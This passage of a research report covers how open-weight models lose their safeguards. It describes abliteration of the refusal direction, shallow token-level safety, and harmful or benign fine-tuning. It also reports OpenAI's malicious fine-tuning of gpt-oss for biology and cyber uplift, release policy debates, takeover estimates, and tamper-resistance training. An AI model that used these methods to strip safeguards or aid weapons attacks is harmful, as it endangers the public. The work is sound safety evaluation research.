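Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains fewer weights, can weaken a model's safeguards as much as full fine-tuning, or more. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) compared the two methods on models that handle both images and text. The training data turned out to include some harmful samples, and the LoRA models were consistently less safe than the fully fine-tuned ones. When the researchers removed those samples and trained again, the two methods produced about equally safe models. Models seem to learn more readily from a small amount of harmful material when trained with LoRA, which matters to a company that fine-tunes on unchecked data.

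### Safety training mostly changes the first few words

One explanation for this fragility is that standard safety training changes little beyond the first few words of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then started the answers of Llama-2 and Google's Gemma models that had no safety training with the first few words of a refusal. With the most effective opening, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The models had learned in pretraining that text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one, so a developer can make a model look safe by changing little more than its first words.

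To see whether developers' own safety training had this effect, the researchers compared the probabilities that models with and without it assigned to each token in a harmful answer. The probabilities differed greatly for the first few tokens and were similar after that. The researchers attributed this to how developers train for safety. People who write example answers have no reason to write a harmful one that breaks off into a refusal, and a model that always refuses at once never produces the later harmful text that raters would mark down.

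A safeguard is weak if it only makes the opening of a harmful answer less likely. The probability of the complete answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose safety training reduces the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The product is 0.0009, so the model looks safe. If fine-tuning then raises the first probability to 0.9, the product becomes 0.81, even though the second probability hasn't changed.

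Qi and colleagues tracked Llama-2 as they fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples. The loss and the gradient were largest at the first few tokens. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

They also tested the explanation directly by adding a penalty to the loss that kept the first five tokens of each response close to the original model's choices. After training on harmful examples, Llama-2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with the penalty and 88.9% without it. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. The penalty prevented nearly all the damage, which is strong evidence that the first few tokens matter. It is useful to a company that runs fine-tuning for its customers, but anyone who has the weights can train without it.

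Shallow training cannot be the whole explanation, however. The same researchers trained a version of Llama-2 to return to refusing even after the first words of a harmful answer. When they supplied the first five words, this version gave a harmful answer 2.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the original. It also lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless examples, but fine-tuning on harmful ones could still remove its safeguards.

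Later work has found other ways to extend the effect of safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training material. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, its models suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as models with standard training. This result concerns attacks that supply the opening words of an answer, which are an easier test than fine-tuning.

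### Refusal depends largely on one direction

Another explanation concerns the model's internal activity. Each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token, which the next layer uses as input. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable properties, such as the topic or language of the text.

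In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found such a direction for refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. When they removed the activity along that direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added activity along it, the models refused harmless ones. Gemma, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

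Abliteration uses this finding to edit the weights, without further training, so that the model can no longer produce activity along the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost at less than $5 for a model with 70 billion weights. After editing, the score of the largest Llama-3 model they edited fell from 79.9 to 79.8 on a broad test of knowledge and from 91.2 to 90.8 on school mathematics. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell in every model. Many of that test's questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

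The method worked less well on some models that also had written safety instructions. Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of a standard set of harmful requests when given Meta's default instructions and 79.9% without them. People running their own copy of an open-weight model can leave the instructions out, so the higher figure is the relevant one.

A single direction is too simple a description of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals of requests that were too vague. Each kind had its own direction, though they shared a common core. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal. Arditi and colleagues had cautioned that they did not know what their direction meant, and that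 it might stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

Later evidence suggests that recognising harm and refusing are largely separate. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured the internal direction for each in gpt-oss and found a similarity of 0.16, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A model can therefore recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. Someone who wants to remove its safeguards can leave that recognition intact and only has to break its connection to the first words of the answer.

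### Harmless fine-tuning also weakens refusals

People can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 on popular collections of ordinary instructions, as a company improving a product might. The share of harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with one collection and from 4.5% to 23.9% with another. For Llama-2, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1% and from 0.6% to 12.1%. The damage was much smaller than with harmful examples, but it is easy to miss. The researchers give the example of a school that customises a chatbot for its pupils and assumes that the original safety training still works.

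How much fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards depends on both the task and the model. In the 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues, the share of harmful answers from Llama-2 rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on summaries of conversations, but only to 3.3% after training on school mathematics. Gemma's share stayed below 3% on both tasks. A developer therefore can't give customers a single figure for the loss of safety, and each customer has to test its own version.

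Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also remove safeguards. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50 examples in which every answer was safe and many were refusals. The model's compliance with their requests about biological weapons rose from almost zero to 74%. This shows that checking training data for harmful content is not enough to protect a model's safeguards. The figure is not comparable with those from 2023, because the models, test questions and training all differed.

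*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied 138 versions of chat models fine-tuned on harmless data. It used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a request is harmful. The probe used on the original model still identified harmful requests without being adjusted. But its reading changed at the last position before the answer begins, and it changed more in models whose refusals had weakened more. The model picks the first token of its answer from that position, so the result links the two explanations of fragility. The opening words change because the signal that should trigger a refusal no longer reaches them intact.

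*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly proposes that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests to a refusal. If the model still recognises harm, this disruption would also explain why refusals can be easy to restore. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) shows that harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards in models that process sound.

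A company can limit the loss of safeguards by including refusals of harmful requests in its fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 such examples to one of their fine-tuning datasets in 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 19.7% of the time, compared with 31.8% without them. That was still well above the 5.5% rate before fine-tuning, and adding 1,000 examples did no better.

### Removing refusals and adding capability

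Removing a model's refusals does not make it more capable. The process is like retraining a model that knows French but has learned always to answer in English. A few dozen French answers would be enough to make it answer in French, because it can already write the language. The same answers would teach almost nothing to a model that had never seen any French. Adding a dangerous skill that a model lacks is harder for the same reason, and it takes suitable training material, more computing power and often an expert to judge the results.

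Removing a model's refusals and training it on a dangerous subject require different tests when a developer fine-tunes its own model to assess how it could be misused, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The first test shows what the model can already do, and the second shows what a better-equipped attacker could add.

*Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) focuses mainly on added capability. Someone who starts from a downloaded model skips pretraining, by far the most expensive stage, and pays only for the extra skill. The paper describes how combining LoRA with less precise storage of the weights cut the memory needed for fine-tuning to a fifteenth. People can also share the work. If one group trains a model on a language and another trains a copy on a task, merging the two gives a model that performs the task in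 that language.

Chan and colleagues use a small group that wants to carry out a chemical attack as their main example. They argue that cheaper fine-tuning would, on balance, lower the cost of such an attack if the group could find training data. They acknowledge that the models of 2023 did not seem helpful for this purpose and that their argument applies more to later ones. Cheaper fine-tuning would also help defenders, for example in finding software flaws, and the researchers are uncertain how the balance between attack and defence would change.

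### The safety gap in larger models

If removing refusals only uncovers what a model already knows, removing them should matter more for models that know more. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this on the Llama-3 models and on Qwen-2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. They estimated each model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying the share of multiple-choice questions on a hazardous subject that it answered correctly by the share of openly dangerous requests it complied with. The safety gap is the difference between this product before and after someone removes the safeguards.

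The multiple-choice questions were harmless. The researchers recorded whichever of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability, even if a refusal was more probable, so refusals could not mask its knowledge. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) offers evidence from models' internals that requiring a single letter suppresses refusal.

The table shows the biology results for the Llama-3 family, whose safeguards the researchers removed by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. The last three columns are calculated from their rounded figures.

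| Model size (weights) | Correct answers, as released | Complied, as released | Complied, fine-tuned | Product, as released | Product, fine-tuned | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (Llama-3.3) | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
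| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Fine-tuning hardly changed the share of correct answers in any of these models. The gap doubled from the smallest model to the largest, partly because larger models answered more questions correctly and partly because they complied more often once fine-tuned. But the 70-billion-weight model had a smaller gap than the 8-billion-weight one because it already complied with 18% of the requests as released. A small gap can therefore mean that a model's safeguards were weak before fine-tuning.

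The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion weights, is an extreme case. It complied with 74% of the biology requests as released and 51% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. In the largest, with 72 billion weights, compliance rose from 21% to 92%. Much of the gap's growth with model size in the Qwen family therefore comes from the small models' failure to refuse requests even before fine-tuning.

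Abliteration left even less of the safeguards. Every model with at least 7 billion weights that Dombrowski and colleagues successfully abliterated complied with at least 98% of the biology requests. Other researchers have found additional refusal directions, but these did not protect the models. The method failed on the smallest Qwen, and Dombrowski's team could not produce a good abliterated version of the largest Llama.

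Fine-tuning can also lower the quality of a model's answers, a drawback for the attacker that the multiple-choice scores do not show. The researchers had another model grade answers to harmless trivia questions. After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, the smallest Llama's score fell from 80% to 58%, while the largest's fell only from 97% to 92%. Abliteration made almost no difference to these scores. The larger models had more dangerous knowledge for an attacker to extract, and fine-tuning also reduced the quality of their answers less.

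These figures are a rough guide to real danger. The study covered two model families, both much weaker than the best open-weight models of late 2026, and neither had safeguards designed to withstand fine-tuning. Answering multiple-choice questions about biology is also far easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that their method would overstate the danger if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones.

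The comparison between model sizes is more reliable than the individual scores. Testing only the released versions would mislead readers, as it would for the hypothetical Tern-70B, because those tests show almost no difference between the largest Llama and the smallest.

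## Malicious fine-tuning as a test before release

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, its researchers fine-tuned the model for harm and measured what it could then do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025) describes this test and explains the reason for it. A determined attacker can change an open-weight model before using it, so counting how often the released version refuses dangerous requests, as developers have usually done, is a flawed way to estimate the risk of misuse.

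One of the tests requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological weapon. The version of the model prepared for release scored about 0% because it always refused. Human experts scored about 20%, and the fine-tuned model scored higher.

### The attacker OpenAI assumed

The study assumes a technically skilled attacker with good systems for training models, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can continue training a finished model but cannot build one as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Someone who could would have little need for gpt-oss. The budget is at least 5,000 times what researchers spent on removing refusals in 2023, which was $200 or less. OpenAI wanted to estimate the upper limit of how dangerous an attacker could make the model. If an attacker with these means could not make it dangerous, one with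 less money probably could not either.

If the well-funded attacker succeeds, however, the cost of the training won't protect anyone for long, because only one group has to pay it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) divide attackers into four levels, from ordinary users to groups with the resources of a model developer. They point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run.

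OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss for the first two. They left out self-improvement because the model was far from a dangerous level and they thought a little more training would not change that.

A model reaches the policy's "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, that enables them to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 below High in all three areas. It had treated a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and chemistry, so gpt-oss seemed most likely to be dangerous in biology.

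### Removing refusals and adding skill

The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, each attempt is scored, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. They used the in-house system with which OpenAI had trained its reasoning models, a system few attackers could match.

Researchers trained a model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, with little or no drop in its score on a difficult science test.

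The researchers then tried to make the model more skilled. For biology, they trained it to search the web while reasoning and gave it specialist material, including extra practice at the skill where it was furthest behind human experts. For cybersecurity, they had it attempt 264 hacking challenges on an isolated computer. It could also browse the web during these challenges, but the researchers blocked every site they found that contained solutions.

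The study describes the training only at this general level, and OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned models. The researchers acknowledge that even an outline might help an attacker, but they judge that the benefits of being open about the method outweigh that risk.

### Results in biology

The main biology results came from four tests. For the newest, biologists with doctorates wrote laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions) that they had used themselves and were not available online. They then described what would happen if someone got a step wrong, and the model had to find the error. Twelve experts answered questions on the same 52 protocols to provide a human baseline.

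The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of o3 that did not refuse.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that is rarely written down | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
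| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on creating a biological weapon | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

The fine-tuned model answered written biology questions well but was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model is also less useful for laboratory work that requires seeing, because it handles only text.

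SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned versions scored about the same as o3, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests.

The researchers also had the model answer each multiple-choice question several times and took the most common answer, but this extra computation did not improve the scores.

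Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models but would not advance them substantially. The fourth row of the table is the main evidence for an increase. Even before malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss clearly outperformed the three open-weight models on the unpublished protocols, so attackers would have got that advantage just by downloading it.

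### Results in cybersecurity

Fine-tuning made much less difference in cybersecurity. The researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player finds a hidden piece of text by exploiting a flaw in a program or website. They kept the professional-level challenges out of the training to use in the final test. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher on these than the original, but the difference could have been due to chance. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3.

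A second set of tests used five simulated networks, called cyber ranges. OpenAI rated four easy and one medium, and expected that a human professional could complete all five. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0%.

Most of the improvement in biology had come from removing refusals and from browsing, but neither helped in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. It failed mostly for reasons unrelated to hacking: it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints and gave up too early on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to carry out long tasks, so training on a few hundred more challenges changed little.

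Other methods, such as training on successful solutions from another model, added no more than four percentage points. A real attacker could also simply try again until something worked. To estimate how much that would help, the researchers fitted a curve to the scores:

success after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α measures how independent repeated attempts are. They are fully independent when α is 1, and the lower α is, the more the model tends to fail in the same way each time. As an invented example, suppose p is 0.2. Seven independent attempts would then be enough to pass a 75% chance of success, but with α at 0.31 it would take about 360.

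The researchers' curve gave an estimate of 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. The estimate is rough because it extends the curve well beyond the number of attempts they made. Needing that many attempts would not stop a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws on a private machine, where failures go unnoticed, but it would be more of an obstacle to someone trying to break into a live network undetected.

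### What the comparisons leave uncertain

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models for harm or give them the same tools, and they accept that this led them to underestimate those models' worst-case capabilities. They partly corrected for this by testing a commercial search product that seems to be built on DeepSeek's model, to see how much browsing would add to what the model could do.

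This error is on the side of caution for the question OpenAI asked. The study compared a fully trained gpt-oss with models that had received no such training, so it probably overstates how much the release added. But the gap is serious if the aim is to know how much danger already existed, because anyone could already download the three rival models and the study does not show how dangerous an attacker could make them.

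OpenAI may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself. Its fine-tuning datasets were small, and those for cybersecurity contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The model worked with basic tools, although earlier research had found that more elaborate setups, such as splitting a task among several copies of a model, improve results. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material out of the original training data and did not try putting it back.

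The scores also have margins of error of several percentage points on some tests. The researchers used a near-final version of gpt-oss, so their figures do not exactly match those in the model card. They judged marginal risk by test scores alone, though a model that is cheaper to run or makes fewer factual errors could help attackers more than an equally capable one.

A more basic doubt is whether o3 was a good marker of safety. OpenAI reasoned that gpt-oss was below High partly because it scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) doubted that anyone could confidently rule out substantial help with weapons from o3, which had outperformed expert virologists on a demanding test. Greenblatt estimated perhaps a 35% chance that o3 was above such a threshold if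 testers drew out its full ability. If o3 was more dangerous than OpenAI believed, a fine-tuned gpt-oss that scored about the same on SecureBio's tests could have been too.

### Outside review of the method

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside parties to comment on its method: METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports that they made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones. In response, it updated an outdated virology test, tried stronger tools and added training material on finding errors in protocols.

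METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and classed 6 as urgent. OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 as adopted, while METR's own table adds up to 8. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out 5 of the 6 urgent recommendations and part of the other. That one asked for clear criteria for High capability, but OpenAI never published its thresholds.

Several of METR's requests concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which models look for errors in laboratory protocols. When OpenAI assessed o3, the model had beaten the expert baseline on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a higher score on this one test might have been enough to move a model into the High category. METR asked OpenAI to check that the test worked properly and to train gpt-oss on more similar material. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, corrected it and retested all the models. Gpt-oss still fell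 short of the experts after the added training, and both changes made that result more credible.

The missing thresholds matter more because so much depended on one test. Readers can see that gpt-oss scored below experts at finding errors, but not whether OpenAI's rule required a model to beat experts on every test, on most of them, or on some combined measure. METR would prefer that developers publish fixed thresholds rather than revise them for each new model. As a compromise, it suggests letting developers update their thresholds regularly if they show them to the public or to outside reviewers before testing begins, so that they can't adjust them after seeing the scores.

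METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. The draft METR received contained preliminary results for OpenAI's o4-mini rather than gpt-oss, which OpenAI fine-tuned later. METR did not measure gpt-oss's overall abilities or consider whether OpenAI should release it. Its review is therefore good evidence that outsiders improved the test, but it is not an endorsement of the decision to publish the weights.

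### The Inkling assessment

The American company Thinking Machines Lab has since reported a similar test. In July 2026 it released the open-weight models Inkling (975 billion weights) and Inkling-Small (276 billion), which process text, images and sound. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence behind the decision to release them: internal tests, early access for four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case abilities.

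Each outside organisation looked for different problems. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage by the model itself. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. These groups tested the model directly, whereas METR had reviewed OpenAI's method.

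Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says that the company tested "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. The card mentions no further training to strengthen a dangerous skill. It gives no scores for these variants, no cost for producing them and no description of the attacker the company had in mind. It reports how the released version responded to harmful requests, including a score of 98.6% on a standard test, but OpenAI's study had shown this kind of figure to be misleading. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) describes the same method and reaches the same conclusion, again without figures for the variants.

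The company concluded that neither model gave attackers material help beyond what other open-weight models already offered. Outsiders cannot check this conclusion the way they can check OpenAI's, which was published with scores, margins of error and named comparison models.

Thinking Machines Lab was more thorough in one respect than OpenAI, whose study judged marginal risk by test scores alone. Thinking Machines Lab argues that showing a model is no more capable than existing ones is not enough, because it might still make the same harmful ability easier to use. The company says it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, low cost of access or ease of customisation would do this.

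Even in its compressed form, Inkling needs at least four of Nvidia's B300 processors. Inkling-Small, released two weeks later, can run on one and scored slightly higher on a widely used bug-fixing test, 80.2% against 77.6%. An assessment that treats hardware cost as protection may therefore be out of date within weeks.

The company changed its procedure for the next model. On 5 November 2026 it launched Inkling 2 Small with closed weights, available only through its own fine-tuning service. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) said that the weights would follow the next week, once outside safety tests were complete. By 1 December, Amazon was listing it among open-weight models. The closed period gave the company a chance to discover problems while it could still withdraw the model. But the company announced the date before the tests had finished, which suggests that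 it did not expect them to change its plans.

The Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in a similar way. In a framework written jointly by Z.AI and the research organisation Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners evaluated the model first, wider access came next, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They call tests of worst-case ability under malicious fine-tuning a necessary step before open release, but do not say whether the evaluations of GLM-5.3 included such a test.

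### Marginal risk as a reason to release

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both justified their releases mainly on the basis of marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues say that OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier models because the company could do so little once the weights were out. A version of the study presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026 is more direct than the original. The researchers write in its abstract that the results led them to believe the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss was limited.

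Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, draw the opposite conclusion from the fact that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. They argue that developers must not decide whether to release a model by comparing it with earlier open releases, because each release would make the next one easier to justify and total risk could grow exponentially.

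The argument for using marginal risk is that it ties restrictions to the harm they would prevent. Bengio and colleagues say that considering marginal risk helps keep interventions proportionate. But they warn that small increases can add up over a series of releases, as in the earlier scam-message example. They call this a "boiling frog" scenario and say that developers need a fixed level of tolerable risk to compare the marginal increases with.

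The gpt-oss tests show how fast the baseline can change. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI at first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out during testing. It reported that these two were advanced enough that gpt-oss did not push the frontier forward significantly. The estimated marginal risk of gpt-oss could therefore fall only because two other companies had released their models.

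*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this practice with a rule in European transport, which requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the best existing ones. The transport rule allows no increase in risk, while AI developers accept small increases. Transport regulators also work with a fairly stable baseline. AI companies have not agreed on one, and they often compare their models with those of competitors, whose models are also becoming more capable.

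Wallace and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They say developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could gradually reach High or more dangerous levels without any obvious jump. In their view, gpt-oss passed both tests because it was below High and added little to what other open models could do. Critics of marginal risk would have no objection to the first reason, provided that OpenAI's assessment against the High threshold was sound.

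A fixed limit is hardest to defend when an equally dangerous model is already online, because withholding the new one might prevent very little harm. But releasing it gives attackers another option, possibly a cheaper or more convenient one, and gives the next developer another precedent. Withholding it is worth more if other developers are likely to do the same. A capability test cannot show whether they would, so this part of the decision depends on a judgement about competitors, and perhaps on the law.

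### Putting a number on absolute risk

Few people have tried to estimate the absolute risk of open release in terms of harm to people. Greenblatt roughly estimated that open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had that ability. This figure is an average over possible outcomes. There might be no deaths in most years and tens of millions in a rare year.

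COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and Greenblatt thought such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the figure of 100,000 requires a larger increase or some allowance for deadlier outbreaks. The estimate depends heavily on how many reasonably competent people want to carry out such an attack, which nobody knows well. One reader of the post calculated that epidemics and pandemics since 1900 have killed the equivalent of about 2.4 million people a year at today's population. Greenblatt's figure would add about 4% to that.

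At a value of $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage would be between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large, but he still thought releasing such models was probably better than withholding them. Open weights help researchers outside the big companies study how to keep AI under human control, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He put the chance that AI systems would eventually take over at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk would outweigh the expected deaths.

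Someone who thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely could accept all of Greenblatt's figures for biology and still conclude that the models should stay closed. Greenblatt would not campaign for releasing them, because release would certainly add risk and its benefit is uncertain. He also thought open release would probably become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research or spread and maintain themselves without human help. Even on this comparatively permissive view, it would be unacceptable for a company to release a model without properly testing whether it could help with biological weapons.

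Tse and colleagues combine absolute and marginal risk in a framework that sorts models into three zones. Developers can release a green-zone model with fully open weights, but only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and maliciously fine-tuned versions. Yellow-zone models need restricted or staged release, and developers suspend the release of red-zone models. The limits should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because an open release reaches every kind of attacker at once. Under the framework, developers should also check periodically whether a series of small increases has changed what is safe to release.

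The same framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models, which fits less well with this approach. Under the framework, models well below that level need only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation. This is reasonable while the best closed models are fairly safe without their filters. Once closed models can do serious harm, an open model can be well behind them and still be dangerous. A developer would need to apply the framework's absolute limits first, and only then compare the model with closed ones.

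Defences also affect how much absolute risk is tolerable. Tse and colleagues include society's ability to withstand harm as one of the four factors in setting a limit, so the same model might be too dangerous to release today but acceptable once hospitals have secured their networks or DNA suppliers screen every order. Thinking Machines Lab takes a similar view and proposes widening access in stages, with defenders among the first to receive a new model. The proposal depends on defences improving as fast as the models do, and the company has not yet said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next.

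### What the 2025 result means now

OpenAI's conclusion concerned one model and the alternatives available in the summer of 2025. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then. On a common test of fixing software bugs, gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% at its highest setting, and Inkling-Small scored 80.2% a year later. On a set of very difficult academic questions, with tools allowed, gpt-oss-120b scored 19.0%, while the *Inkling Model Card* reports 54.7% for GLM-5.2. Differences in how the companies ran the tests may explain part of these gaps but are unlikely to explain all of them.

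The cybersecurity result is the most out of date. In 2025, gpt-oss failed mainly because it managed long tasks badly, and later models have made some of their largest gains on such tasks. Amazon (2026) tested several models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 63.3% and Amazon's own Ergo 46.2%. GPT-5.5, one of the best closed models in April, scored 13.1%. Lee's working attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 show that an open-weight model can now also succeed against real software. The 0% that gpt-oss scored on simulated networks therefore doesn't indicate what a current open-weight model could do.

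Malicious fine-tuning also may not always add as little in cybersecurity as it did then. The model lost track of time and misread the output of its tools, which limited how much extra practice at hacking could help. A model without those weaknesses might gain more from the same training, or it might already be so capable that training adds little. Developers can find out only by repeating the test on each new model.

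Later developers can rarely use the 2025 study's comparison in biology. OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was safe enough because it scored below o3, but open-weight models have since overtaken closed models far newer than o3 on many general tests. Scoring below the best closed models of 2026 would not show that they are safe, because a model can score below a dangerous model and still be dangerous. Developers need a threshold based directly on harm, such as whether the model enables novices to complete the difficult steps of laboratory work. Progress on general tests does not prove that today's open-weight models have crossed such a threshold, but the result for gpt-oss gives no reason to think that they are below it.

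Developers can more easily argue now than in 2025 that releasing a model adds little marginal risk, because there are more strong open-weight models to compare it with. A developer whose model is slightly behind Kimi K3.1 Pro can truthfully say that it adds little in general ability, even if Kimi K3.1 Pro was too dangerous to release. The developer would have to fine-tune both models for harmful tasks to find out how much either could help an attacker.

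Wallace and colleagues expected their result to be temporary. They wrote that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. To keep releasing weights safely, developers would then need ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks, and society would need stronger defences against biological and cyber attacks.

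## Training methods meant to resist fine-tuning

A developer cannot stop people from fine-tuning a model they have downloaded, but it can try to train the model so that harmful fine-tuning takes longer, costs more or produces a worse model. Researchers call this tamper resistance and have proposed dozens of ways to achieve it. Some help against weak attacks, but in a broad comparison published in 2026, none withstood attackers who could choose their own data and try many settings. Some also made the model much worse at ordinary tasks.

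### Simulating an attack during training

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) was an early proposal for training a model to stay useful for its intended purpose but be hard to adapt to a particular harmful task, so that an attacker would need more computing power, data or skill. The method borrows from meta-learning, which usually looks for starting weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly. Here, the search is for weights that make the model learn the harmful task slowly.

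Their experiments used an older and simpler kind of language model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended the idea to a modern chat model with 8 billion weights. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), works on two levels. On the inner level, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model. On the outer level, the developer adjusts the weights that the attacker starts from:

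Inner level: A(w) = the weights after attack A has fine-tuned w for 64 steps

Outer level: choose w to minimise a × average of H(A(w)) + b × R(w)

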